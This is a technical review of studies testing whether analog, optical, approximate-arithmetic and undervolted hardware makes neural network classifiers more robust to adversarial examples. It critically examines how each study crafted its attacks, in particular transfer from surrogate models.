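In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025, Lammie and colleagues used IBM's 64-core HERMES Project Chip. Each core multiplies using a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so the chip holds about 4.2 million weights. Each cell contains four phase-change devices, two for the positive part of a weight and two for the negative part. The analog circuits do only the matrix multiplications, and the rest of the network runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

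Several kinds of noise affect each multiplication. Programming noise is the fixed deviation that remains after the conductances are set, and read noise is their later fluctuation. Output noise comes from the amplifiers and other circuits that process each column's summed current before it reaches the converters.

Lammie and colleagues also built a statistical model of the chip from measurements. The model draws each weight's programming error from a normal distribution whose spread depends on the size of the weight. It looks up the spread of the read noise from the conductance and adds output noise of the same average size to every column. The output noise also represents voltage losses along the wires and other small circuit distortions, which the model treats as random. GENIEx, the crossbar simulator, instead treats such distortions as repeatable functions of the input.

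The chip model can match the chip's average behaviour, but it cannot reproduce the particular programming errors of one physical chip. An attacker with only the model therefore knows how large the errors usually are, but not the error in any given weight.

### Hardware-aware training and the five platforms

The main test used a small residual network, ResNet9s, on CIFAR-10. Lammie and colleagues first trained it normally, then retrained it with simulated hardware errors. During retraining, they perturbed the weights with random noise whose standard deviation, 0.08, came from measurements of the hardware.

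They compared five platforms:

| Platform | Weights | Clean accuracy | Where they crafted the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact software | Original | 88.42% | On the same platform |
| Exact software | Retrained with noise | 87.80% | On the same platform |
| Simulated digital accelerator | Retrained, then rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% | On the same platform |
| Chip model | Retrained with noise | 84.85% | On the same platform |
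| Physical chip | Retrained with noise | 84.31% | On the chip model |

The chip was 4.11 points less accurate than the original network and 3.49 points less accurate than exact software running the retrained weights. That software is close to a noise-free copy of the chip, but not identical, because Lammie and colleagues calibrated the input and conductance ranges after transferring the weights.

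The second row separates the effect of training from the effect of the hardware, which the simulations by Joksas and colleagues could not do.

### Attack success on the chip

Lammie and colleagues used PGD, the Square Attack and OnePixel, a gradient-free attack that changes one or a few pixels. For each attack, they increased the number of steps and the size of the change together until, judged by eye, an altered image no longer seemed to belong to its original class. They measured the attack success rate among images that the platform classified correctly without an attack.

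The original network was the easiest to attack. Retraining with noise lowered the attack success rate even in exact software, the digital accelerator lowered it further, and the physical chip had the lowest rate for all three attacks. The study plots these comparisons as curves without printing the values, so they establish the ranking but not the size of the differences. It prints success rates only for a check on an ordinary floating-point network with 88.39% clean accuracy. A two-step PGD attack fooled that network on 85.34% of the images it had classified correctly, and a OnePixel attack that changed three pixels fooled it on 64.81%.

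The chip might look robust merely because it gets borderline images wrong before the attack, which removes them from the count. Suppose an attack succeeds on half the images that the noise-free copy classifies correctly, and the 3.49 points of clean accuracy that the chip loses all come from that half. The success rate would then fall from 50% to 47.9%. This selection effect is too small to explain a large difference between the curves, but it could explain part of a small one.

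A bigger problem is that each platform received different adversarial inputs. Attacks may have succeeded less often on the chip because its errors corrected some answers, or because the noise in the chip model made the attacker produce worse examples.

When PGD attacks the chip model, the gradients change with every draw of the noise. Lammie and colleagues repeated their evaluations ten times, but they do not describe averaging gradients over repeated draws while crafting the examples. Däubener and Fischer found that such averaging makes attacks on stochastic networks stronger. PGD does a little averaging anyway, because each step uses a new draw, but a two-step attack does almost none.

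Noise can also make the Square Attack and OnePixel stop too early, even though neither uses gradients. If an image lies half a noise standard deviation on the correct side of the boundary in the flat model from earlier, the noisy target misclassifies it on 31% of passes. A search that stops at the first wrong answer has an 84% chance of stopping within five such queries, and the example it keeps will usually fail on the next pass. An attacker could avoid this by checking each apparent success several times.

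Lammie and colleagues do not report how often the chip-model examples succeed on exact software with the same retrained weights, which would separate the two explanations. If the examples succeeded much more often there than on the chip, the chip's errors would be correcting answers, and if they did no better, the examples would be weak.

The experiment also did not include an attack crafted on an independently trained network, so it does not show how much the noise would reduce the success of a surrogate attack. Examples crafted on the original network would not have been independent either, because the retraining started from that network's weights.

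### Which noise protects

To find out which errors mattered, Lammie and colleagues ran the chip model with only one random source at a time. They tested noise in the weights and at the output, each either fixed or fresh. A stronger source would change more answers, so they adjusted each one until it lowered clean accuracy by the same amount, an average of 5 or 10 points below exact software. The table gives the standard deviations this required. Weights and outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within each location.

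| Noise | For a 5-point loss | For a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Weights, fresh | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Output, fixed | 0.389 | 0.470 |
| Output, fresh | 0.410 | 0.493 |

Fixed and fresh noise of about the same strength reduced accuracy by the same amount on average. This is expected, because a single pass through a randomly chosen chip is statistically like a single pass with a fresh error. Accuracy varied more between repetitions with fixed noise, since one unlucky draw affects the whole test set. In practice, some chips would be less accurate than others.

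Lammie and colleagues then ran PGD against the versions with a 5-point loss. Output noise lowered the attack success rate more than weight noise did. Whether the noise was fixed or fresh made no difference.

A network whose errors are fixed at programming had the same measured robustness as one whose errors change on every pass. This weakens the common explanation that analog chips resist attacks because they are unpredictable, since fixed errors should then have protected less.

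The equal success rates do not show that the attacker's ignorance is irrelevant, because the study does not specify whether the simulated target kept the fixed errors used to craft the attack. If the target had a new set of fixed errors, the attacker knew no more about them than about fresh noise, so equal success rates would be unsurprising. If it kept the same set, the attacker had the exact errors and still did no better, which would be much stronger evidence that ignorance is irrelevant.

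The two kinds of noise are also no longer equivalent when an attacker can resubmit an image or measure the chip, and a single-pass success rate does not reflect either difference.

Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise protects more because it does not depend on the input. If every weight in a layer has an independent error of standard deviation s, the layer's output has an error of standard deviation s‖x‖, which grows with the size of the input x. Output noise stays the same size, so it is relatively stronger when the signal is weak. This may affect adversarial examples more than clean images, but the experiment does not show this.

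The study concludes that the noise's dependence on the input matters and its location does not. The experiment cannot support this distinction, because all the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did. Testing input-dependent noise at the output would separate the two factors. The hardware-aware training may also have contributed, since it had prepared the network for noise in its weights.

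The difference between output noise and weight noise persisted when the researchers mixed them. As they replaced more of the output noise with weight noise, holding the total loss of clean accuracy at about 5 points, PGD's success rose roughly in proportion. With weight noise alone, the simulated chip needed a standard deviation of at least 0.125 to match the measured robustness of the full chip model, which lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. The full model lost only 3.57 points. Weaker weight noise, which lowered clean accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points, gave much less protection.

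In a simulation, drift also lowered clean accuracy, from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. Measured robustness tended to increase over the same period, so any drop in attack success came with a loss of more than six points of clean accuracy by the end of the week.

Lammie and colleagues propose that designers could keep or add output noise as a defence. They also expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog devices more precise. However, their ranking of noise sources comes from attacks crafted on noisy models. Output noise may have ranked highest partly because it disrupted the crafting, and it would not have this effect on examples crafted on a surrogate model.

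### Attacks with the chip in the loop

An attacker with full access to the chip can measure its particular errors. Lammie and colleagues did this for PGD by first estimating the weights that the chip was really using. They sent 2,000 random input vectors through each crossbar and chose the matrix Ĝ that best explained the outputs:

> Ĝ = argmin over G of Σ_b ‖G x_b − ỹ_b‖₂.

Here x_b is an input and ỹ_b is the chip's noisy output. Each output column has up to 256 unknown weights, so 2,000 measurements give about eight equations per unknown. The fit therefore averages out some of the fresh noise and captures much of the fixed programming error.

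At each step of the attack, the researchers ran the current image on the chip and recorded the inputs to every layer and the final scores. They inserted these values and the estimated weights into a digital copy of the network, computed the gradient there, and used it to alter the image for the next step. OnePixel used only the scores. Because the steps had to run one after another, the attacks were slow, so the researchers used a subset of 1,000 images, 100 from each class.

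Examples crafted in this way fooled the chip more often than examples crafted on the chip model, so measuring the particular chip helped the attacker. Even so, attacks on the chip succeeded less often than attacks crafted and tested on the simulated digital accelerator.

That comparison again uses different examples for each platform, and the attacker was weaker than full access would allow. The weight estimate averages over many multiplications, but the recorded layer inputs and final scores come from individual noisy passes. Lammie and colleagues describe no averaging of those values or of the resulting gradients. An attacker with the chip could run each image many times and average the results before changing it. This would be slow on their equipment but still possible.

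The researchers' results give some reason to doubt their claim that such examples are specific to one chip. The chip model and the physical chip have different programming errors, yet examples crafted on the model had similar success rates on both. Chip-specific examples should have lost much of their effect on the physical chip. Attacks with the chip in the loop were more successful, which does suggest some specificity, but the researchers did not test those examples on a second chip.

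Measuring Ĝ would also give someone without the target's weights a close approximation of them. This differs from training an independent surrogate, so the procedure's success or failure is not evidence about how well adversarial examples transfer from such a surrogate.

### Larger networks and attention

Lammie and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger networks using the chip model. One was a wide residual network that classified iNaturalist 2021 photographs into 10,000 species of plants and animals. Its clean accuracy was 59.31% in exact software after retraining and 57.66% on the chip model. The order of attack success rates was similar to that in the CIFAR-10 test, and the chip model was the hardest to attack.

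The other network, the language model RoBERTa, would need roughly 30 times the chip's capacity, so it could not be tested on the physical chip. Its task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After retraining, clean accuracy was 85.72% in exact software, 82.69% on the simulated digital accelerator and 81.96% on the chip model.

The attack searched for a probability distribution over altered texts and used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to keep the alterations close to the original. The chip model was again harder to fool. But some alterations may have changed the correct answer, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. In one example, Poirot replies "no", and the model must judge the claim that he agreed. The attack replaced "no" with "mage", which removed the word that made the claim a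 contradiction, yet the two versions had a BERTScore of 0.96.

Both simulations extend the result to other networks, but the attacks were still crafted on the platforms being tested. A language model's components may also respond to noise very differently. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) simulated analog noise in several pretrained language models. Despite the title, they tested no attacks and measured only how noise changed the models' performance and internal behaviour.

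Leaving noise on in only one type of component at a time showed that the query, key and value projections were the most sensitive. They prepare the information that attention uses to compute how much words matter to each other. The feed-forward layers, which process each position after attention has combined the words, were the least sensitive. In RoBERTa, the attention patterns also differed more from their noise-free versions in higher layers. *ABNAT* (2026), a paper on training transformers for noisy hardware, likewise found that changes in attention accumulate with depth and differ between attention heads.

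Noise might therefore disrupt an attack that depends on particular attention patterns more easily than one that works through the feed-forward layers. The disruption would also affect clean text, and none of these studies tested whether it makes adversarial texts fail more often than it makes ordinary answers wrong.

### An optical layer with secret weights

The optical co-processor tested by Cappelli and colleagues sends light through a material that scatters it. The input pattern determines the incoming light, and a sensor measures the intensity of the light that comes out. In mathematical terms, the device computes

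> m = |Ux|²,

where x is the input, U is a large matrix of random complex numbers, and the square applies to each output separately. Each input value must be a single bit, so a preceding step turns the network's continuous activations into one of two values. The device returns its outputs with 8-bit precision.

The material fixes the entries of U. They are random in that nobody chose them, but they stay the same between passes, and the network learns to work with them. U is therefore neither fresh noise nor an error in an intended matrix. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing U, because the gradient through the optical layer is hard to calculate without it.

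Someone with direct access can estimate U from the device's outputs. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 entries, Cappelli and colleagues put the time at 72 minutes for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for an error of 8%. The operator can obtain a new matrix by changing a property of the light, such as its wavelength, and then needs to retrain only the classifier. This is easier than replacing the fixed errors of a memristive chip, but an attacker using a surrogate does not need to know U.

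The secret matrix also creates a problem for the defender. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the weights of each layer, and this is impossible when one layer's weights are unknown. Cappelli and colleagues instead used a method based on direct feedback alignment. For a fully connected layer i, the two rules for changing the weights are

> backpropagation: ΔWᵢ = −[(Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ δᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ
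>
> direct feedback alignment: ΔWᵢ = −[(Bᵢ e) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ.

In both rules, hᵢ₋₁ is the layer's input, aᵢ is its output before the activation function f, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Backpropagation multiplies the next layer's error signal, δᵢ₊₁, by that layer's weights. Direct feedback alignment replaces this product with a synthetic gradient, Bᵢe, which is the error e at the network's final output multiplied by a fixed random matrix Bᵢ. During training, the network's weights adapt so that this random signal becomes useful for updating them.

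The researchers used the synthetic gradient only for the layer just below the optical device. They trained the layers above the device with ordinary backpropagation and passed the synthetic signal back through the convolutional layers below in the usual way.

### Examples from a separate network

For the transfer test, Cappelli and colleagues crafted PGD examples on a VGG-16, a standard convolutional image-classification network, trained with ordinary backpropagation. They submitted these examples to two kinds of target, another ordinary VGG-16 and a version with the physical optical device. To build the optical version, they trained a VGG-16 with synthetic gradients, inserted the device after its convolutional layers, and retrained only the classifier. They counted only images that both the source and the target classified correctly before the attack.

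Across attack strengths, the optical target was 15 to 45 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary target on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Of the two optical versions, the one with lower clean accuracy was more robust. On CIFAR-10, the optical versions classified about 85% and 80% of clean images correctly, and the ordinary target about 85%.

This test is closer to the main question than anything in the chip study because it used physical analog hardware and an attacker without the target's weights. But the targets differed in more than hardware. The ordinary target had the same architecture and training method as the surrogate, while the optical target had a different classifier and had learned its image features by another method. Djilani and colleagues found that an attack can lose most of its effect when the surrogate and target were trained differently,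 even if both run on exact hardware.

Cappelli and colleagues investigated this with an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. They used CIFAR-10 and trained all the networks to similar clean accuracy, so that lower accuracy would not make a network appear more robust. A VGG-16 trained with synthetic gradients and no optical layer was already robust to the transferred examples. Adding the binary step did not reduce this robustness, but adding the random projection did. With both steps, which together make up the optical layer, the network was less robust than with synthetic-gradient training alone.

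The optical layer therefore did not cause the protection against transferred examples, and in this comparison it weakened that protection. The researchers could avoid the loss by training the convolutional layers first and adding the optical layer afterwards, as in the main test. This order preserved the robustness of the learned features, but the optical layer did not increase it.

Their explanation is that synthetic gradients make the network learn different features than backpropagation does, so attacks crafted on a network trained one way transfer poorly to a network trained the other way. If so, an attacker might recover much of the lost success by training the surrogate with synthetic gradients too. Cappelli and colleagues did not test such a surrogate. Until someone does, the gain of up to 45 points is best understood as protection against an attacker whose surrogate was trained by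 a different method than the defended network.

The optical layer had a much larger effect on query attacks. The strongest one they tried, which searches for a good combination of pixel changes using up to 15,000 queries, fooled the ordinary network on every image. It fooled the optical network on 70% of images from CIFAR-10 and 76% from CIFAR-100. The binary step and random projection contributed most when used together. Cappelli and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the binary step, which makes the search harder to navigate. This explanation does not apply to a finished example from a surrogate. (They simulated the optical device for these query tests.)

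### Adding the optical layer to robust networks

In *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), some of the same researchers later added the optical device to nine adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They kept the convolutional layers unchanged and replaced the final classifier with one that included the device. They trained the new classifier on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for ten passes through the data.

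In their transfer test, they crafted attacks on each original network and tested them on the version with the new classifier. In all nine cases, that version was more accurate under these attacks than the original network was under direct attack. The paper shows the sizes of the gains only in a chart. Clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved, with one exception.

The original network is a poor substitute for an independently trained surrogate because it shares all its convolutional layers with the target. It also differs from a noise-free copy of the target, because the target has a newly trained classifier. Some examples that rely on the old classifier's exact decision boundary would probably fail on any new classifier, including one running on ordinary digital hardware.

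An ablation in simulation supports this interpretation. The researchers took one of the nine networks, a ResNet-18, and removed in turn the binary step, the synthetic-gradient training, the secrecy of the matrix and the squaring. None of these changes had much effect on accuracy under transferred attacks, but removing the secrecy or the synthetic-gradient training greatly reduced accuracy under white-box attacks.

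They found a possible explanation while studying the Square Attack, where again no component of the optical defence accounted for the gain. Retraining an ordinary fully connected classifier on unaltered images, with no optical device, produced the same robustness. They did not report this control for the transferred attacks, so it is unclear whether those gains also came simply from replacing the classifier.

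## Digital circuits that compute with errors: approximate multipliers and lowered voltage

Digital chips normally give exact results, but engineers can save power by allowing some errors. One method replaces the multiplier with a simpler circuit whose products are slightly wrong. Another runs an ordinary circuit at a voltage so low that some calculations do not finish in time. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys approximate arithmetic, reduced precision and skipped computations, all of which rely on neural networks tolerating small errors. Several groups have proposed using such errors to defend against adversarial examples. They crafted most of their attacks on a noise-free copy of the target model, and they trained most of their surrogate models on the target's outputs.

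### How an approximate multiplier errs

In *Defensive Approximation* (2020), Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues designed an approximate multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The design approximates only the multiplication of the mantissas, because errors in the exponent can ruin a network's accuracy.

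Mantissa multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. A grid of small circuits called full adders sums shifted copies of one number. Each full adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry bit C from its neighbour, and returns a sum bit and a new carry. Guesmi and colleagues replaced the exact rule with a much cruder one:

An exact full adder computes Sum = A ⊕ B ⊕ C and sets Carry to 1 if at least two of A, B and C are 1. The approximate adder sets Sum = B and Carry = A.

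The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the exact sum bit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The approximate adder passes two of its inputs through unchanged and ignores the third. Of the eight possible inputs, four give a wrong sum bit, and two of those four also give a wrong carry. For example, with A = 0 and B = C = 1, the correct total is 2, but the approximate adder returns 1.

The whole multiplier has an average relative error of 33%. In a test with 100 million random products, 96% came out too large in magnitude, and the error tended to grow with the numbers being multiplied. The same two numbers always produce the same wrong product, on every chip of the same design. A follow-up paper, *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that the error does not change over time for the same input.

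They simulated the multiplier in the convolutional layers of two image classifiers, LeNet-5 for MNIST's handwritten digits and AlexNet for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 97.93% to 97.67% for LeNet-5 and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet.

### Attacks from the exact network

In the main test, the attacker crafts examples on the exact network and submits them to the approximate one, which has the same weights and architecture and differs only in its multiplier. The attack therefore comes from a noise-free copy of the target, although Guesmi and colleagues call this a test of transferability.

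The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attacker trained a surrogate on the approximate network's outputs. HEAP is an earlier approximate multiplier with an average relative error of 12%. Every attack had a 100% success rate against exact networks.

| Attack | LeNet-5, new multiplier | LeNet-5, HEAP | AlexNet, new multiplier | LeNet-5, new multiplier, surrogate attack |
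|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 16% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 30% | 31% | 0% |
| JSMA (gradients, few pixels) | 9% | 42% | 32% | 13% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| Local search (scores only) | 18% | 41% | 36% | 26% |
| Boundary attack (labels only) | 17% | 22% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump (labels only) | 2% | 4% | 12% | 0% |

These are among the largest effects reported for inexact hardware. The choice of images may be part of the reason. A single FGSM step rarely fools a network on every image, so the 100% suggests that the researchers kept only examples that had fooled the exact network. Such a count would leave out any correct answers that the approximate multiplier turned into errors.

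But selection alone does not explain the results. In the flat model, random errors correct at most half of the successful attacks, while the approximate multiplier stopped between 62% and 99% of them. Either the examples lay in small regions that the model misclassifies, or the errors systematically counteracted the attack.

Guesmi and colleagues favour an explanation based on a systematic pattern in the errors. The errors grow with the product, so a filter that matches part of the image responds even more strongly than it should. They argue that this makes the network more confident, so an attacker needs a larger change to overturn its answer. They define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the runner-up. In a sample of 1,000 digits, fewer than 20% had a confidence above 0.8 on the exact network, compared with 74.5% on the approximate one.

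But confidence can rise without any gain in robustness. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Doubling both scores changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, and the gap rises from 0.46 to 0.76. Doubling never changes which class scores higher, so every adversarial example still works. If each of LeNet-5's two convolutional layers enlarged its output by a third, the scores would grow by nearly 80% (ignoring constant terms), which could produce much of the extra confidence.

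HEAP is further evidence against this explanation. It enlarges products in only 34% of cases, and its heat maps show weaker responses to important features, yet it stopped almost as many FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks as the new multiplier did. The two designs differed most on JSMA and local search, so amplification might help against those attacks, but the protection they share must have another cause.

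The size of the errors seems to matter more. In the follow-up, Guesmi and colleagues tested BFloat16, a standard 16-bit format that keeps seven bits of the mantissa, which introduces errors of less than 1%. All the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the exact AlexNet also fooled the BFloat16 version.

### When the attacker copies the approximate network

The surrogate test in the last column of the table is closer to the main question. The attacker queries the approximate LeNet-5, trains a surrogate on its outputs, and crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate. These examples succeeded at most 27% of the time, while the same attack on the exact LeNet-5 always succeeded.

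The 100% transfer rate is difficult to believe. DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so another network would need an almost identical boundary to be fooled every time. In the malware study by Nasr and colleagues, retraining the same architecture cut an attack's success from 90% to 35%. The two rates also come from different surrogates. The approximate network may have been harder to imitate, and Guesmi and colleagues do not report how often examples crafted on its surrogate fooled the noise-free copy.

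PGD's results suggest that at least some of the surrogates were poor. Examples crafted with PGD on the noise-free copy succeeded 28% of the time, but those crafted on the surrogate that had learned the approximate network's behaviour never did. Roy and colleagues found the opposite with simulated crossbars, where examples crafted on surrogates trained on the inexact hardware's scores reduced the target's accuracy to almost zero. Roy's attacker had an advantage, because scores carry more information than labels.

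Guesmi and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the approximate network. Crafting one example in their simulation took five or six days, so they could test only a few images. DeepFool's changes to the images were 5.12 larger in L₂ distance than on the exact network, but the Carlini-Wagner attack's were only 1.23 larger. Unless DeepFool had found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack on the exact network, most of its increase came from missing smaller changes that would have fooled the approximate network.

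The follow-up paper introduces a faster 16-bit version of the approximate multiplier and runs PGD against a network that uses it. Accuracy on MNIST stayed as high as 85% at a budget of ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, on which no ten-class digit classifier can average much above 10%. PGD must therefore have missed far stronger adversarial examples. The cause, which the paper itself identifies, is that stacked approximate layers can reduce the gradient to almost zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

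They report a similar 90% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In those tests, they kept the first convolutional layer exact, because approximating every layer had reduced accuracy by 14% in AlexNet and 26% in VGG-11, a deeper network. They acknowledge that an attacker could replace the multiplier with a smooth function that models it to recover useful gradients. An attacker with an exact surrogate does not have the problem of missing gradients.

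### Eight other multipliers

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, repeated the experiment with different circuits. They ran LeNet-5 on MNIST using eight approximate 8-bit multipliers and one exact one from EvoApprox8b, a public library. In their main tests, they crafted every attack on the exact network, again a noise-free copy. They discarded multipliers that lowered clean accuracy below 90%.

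| Attack | ε | Exact multiplier | Best of the eight | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.05 | 97% | 96% | 70% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.1 | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.2 | 59% | 59% | 24% |
| Single gradient step, L∞ | 0.25 | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| Random uniform noise, L∞ | 1 | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| Contrast reduction, L₂ | 1.5 | 98% | 98% | 45% |

None of the eight approximate multipliers beat the exact one in any of these tests. At ε = 0.2, the exact network misclassified 41% of images under PGD, including a few it already got wrong without the attack. If an approximate multiplier had corrected 72% of the errors PGD caused, as Guesmi's did, without adding new ones, its accuracy would have been about 88%, but the best of the eight reached 59%.

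Siddique and Hoque emphasise the result for the contrast reduction attack, which lowered accuracy by 53% on an approximate network and by 0.06% on the exact one. They attribute the larger drop to a multiplier called L40, but their accuracy figures show that the network using L40 still scored 87% and that the one using another multiplier, JV3, fell to 45%. They also measure the 53-point drop from the exact network's 98%. The JV3 network classified 93% of clean images correctly, so the attack itself lowered its accuracy by 48 points.

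Neither contrast reduction, which fades the whole image evenly, nor random noise is crafted to fool a model, so the approximate networks' losses on these two rows have little to do with adversarial transfer. They show that some of these networks tolerate ordinary distortion poorly, which probably also contributes to their errors under PGD.

The two teams got very different results with the same architecture and images. One possible reason is that the circuits' errors differ in size. L40's mean error is 1.54%, compared with about 3% for HEAP and 8% for Guesmi's new multiplier, if both teams scale the error by the largest possible product. Larger errors might undo more attacks, but the less accurate multipliers in Siddique and Hoque's set generally did worse. The teams also counted results differently. Siddique and Hoque scored every test image, including those misclassified because of the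 multipliers' errors. The attacks are difficult to compare because Guesmi's transfer tables give no perturbation budgets.

On CIFAR-10, Siddique and Hoque found the approximate AlexNets about as robust to gradient attacks as the exact one, so they left out the figures. Guesmi's AlexNet had stopped at least 62% of such attacks.

Siddique and Hoque also considered an attacker who knows neither the target's architecture nor its multiplier. They conclude that examples crafted on an exact network with a different structure transfer to approximate networks. This is the closest test of the main question among studies of approximate multipliers, and its result counts against the defence, although successful transfer does not rule out a small gain in robustness.

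### Why lowering the voltage causes errors

Digital circuits work to a clock. At each tick, a circuit stores whatever its gates have computed since the previous tick, so every chain of gates has to finish within one clock period T. Gates switch more slowly at a lower supply voltage V. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation:

> delay ∝ V / (V − V_th)^α, with correct operation only if delay ≤ T.

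V_th is the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, and α is a constant between 1 and 2. If V_th is 0.4 volts and α is 1.3, for example, lowering V from 1.0 to 0.8 volts makes the gates 36% slower. If the clock speed stays the same, a chain that used to need 70% of the clock period now needs 95% and still works, but one that needed 80% now needs 108%. The circuit then stores that chain's value before it is final, which is called a timing fault.

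Whether a fault occurs depends on the numbers being processed. Adding 1 to the binary number 0111 sends a carry through every position, while adding 1 to 0000 changes a single bit. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, add that faults also depend on the circuit's previous state and temperature, so in practice they look random. But the slowest chains are in fixed places on each chip, and those places differ between chips because of manufacturing differences. Timing faults therefore combine a deviation that is fixed for each chip with noise that varies from one computation to the next.

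Faults also become frequent very suddenly as the voltage drops. On an Intel Core i7-5557U processor, Islam and colleagues saw about one faulty multiplication in a billion when they lowered the voltage by 107 millivolts, and one in 100,000 when they lowered it by 115 millivolts. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the system.

### Lowered voltage as a defence for image classifiers

Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, proposed running classifiers on a chip at lowered voltage. They tried it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and faults appeared between 0.660 and 0.648 volts. The board's control processor crashed frequently in that range because it shared a power supply with the arithmetic circuits, so they injected random bit flips into the arithmetic units and ran most of their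 tests in a software simulation.

Clean accuracy fell in the same way in the simulation and on the FPGA. However, the FPGA's errors were also injected, so this comparison does not show that either matches real timing faults.

The networks were DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on ImageNet. The attacker knew the original network fully but not the chip's errors. On average, the defended networks correctly classified 50–55% of adversarial images. Majumdar and colleagues had briefly retrained each network on the faulty hardware to recover its clean accuracy, so that figure includes the effect of retraining.

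Their ImageNet results show how much the retraining contributed. In the simulations below, each error flips half the bits of an affected value. The third column averages ten attack variants.

| Defence | Unaltered images handled correctly | Adversarial images corrected | FGSM images corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors alone | 77.4% | 18.1% | 4% |
| Errors and brief retraining | 93.0% | 51.4% | 5% |
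| Errors and retraining on soft labels | 89.9% | 52.4% | 10% |

(Soft labels are the network's own class probabilities, which replace the single correct answer during retraining.)

Errors alone corrected fewer than a fifth of the adversarial images. Retraining nearly tripled that, perhaps because it restored accuracy lost to the errors, or because it changed the weights the attacker had relied on. Majumdar and colleagues do not report how often the retrained networks were right on exact hardware, so the robustness gain from the errors is unknown and may be much smaller than 50 points.

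FGSM was the exception. On ImageNet, the defence corrected only 1–12% of FGSM images across all its versions and error types. One explanation, from the margin argument, is that FGSM images can land far beyond the decision boundary.

However, the exact VGG16's confidence in its wrong answers does not fit that explanation. It averaged 63.9% on FGSM images, the lowest for any attack, and 100% and 95.5% on images from the two variants of EAD, an optimised attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's. If score margins decided the outcome, errors should have restored the right answer most often for FGSM images. But with retraining on soft labels, they did so for about 60% of the EAD images and 10% of the FGSM ones.

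The optimised attacks may instead have found small regions of inputs where the model is wrong with high confidence under its exact weights but not under slightly different ones. A single FGSM step cannot search for such regions. Xie and colleagues saw the same contrast when they resized images at random. An adversarial example that transfers from an independently trained surrogate cannot depend on the target's exact weights either, so in this respect it resembles the FGSM images more than the optimised ones. The 1–12% figure may therefore be a better guide to surrogate attacks than the average of 50–55%, but this is a guess because Majumdar and colleagues did not test a surrogate.

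They also proposed detecting adversarial images by running each image once without errors and once with them, and raising an alarm if the answers differ. This detected 90% of adversarial images on VGG16 and 77% on DenseNet, counting any change of answer, even from one wrong class to another. False alarms limit the method's usefulness. If it caught 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, and 1% of all images were adversarial, only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine.

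To test the defence against attackers who know about it, Majumdar and colleagues crafted Carlini-Wagner examples on one simulated faulty device and submitted them to another with a different pattern of errors. The defence still detected 81% of them at an error rate of 0.2%, and 100% at 2%, though at 2% it also misjudged about 20% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Examples crafted with random errors were slightly easier to detect at most error rates, with 88% to 100% detected. Owning one device therefore gave an attacker little advantage against another. But both devices ran the same network, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer between models.

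### Malware detectors: a direct transfer test

Islam and colleagues tested transfer from a separate model. Their target was a hardware malware detector, a small neural network that classifies programs as malicious or benign based on the types of instructions they execute. The attacker queries the detector, trains a surrogate on its outputs, and uses the surrogate's gradients to choose instructions to add to the malware that don't change what it does, such as adding zero to a number. When the detector computed without errors, adding one instruction to each block of code lowered the detection rate from about 92% to about 24%.

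The researchers then simulated timing faults. At a fault rate of 10%, the detector's accuracy on unmodified programs fell by only about 2%, but the attacker's surrogates copied it less well. Their agreement with the detector fell from 99.1% to 75.5%, or from 99.2% to 86.0% if the attacker had the detector's training data.

The abstract presents this as protection against transfer, but in the results section, evasive malware succeeded more often as the fault rate rose. Islam and colleagues explain that too many faults damage the detector's accuracy, including its ability to recognise evasive malware. Evasion increased even though the surrogates also got worse at higher fault rates, which should have hindered the attacker. The paper shows the evasion rates only in a chart.

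The detector may not even stay hard to copy. If the faults really are random, an attacker can submit each program many times and train the surrogate on the majority answer. An attacker who trains a surrogate on public malware samples doesn't need any answers from the target.

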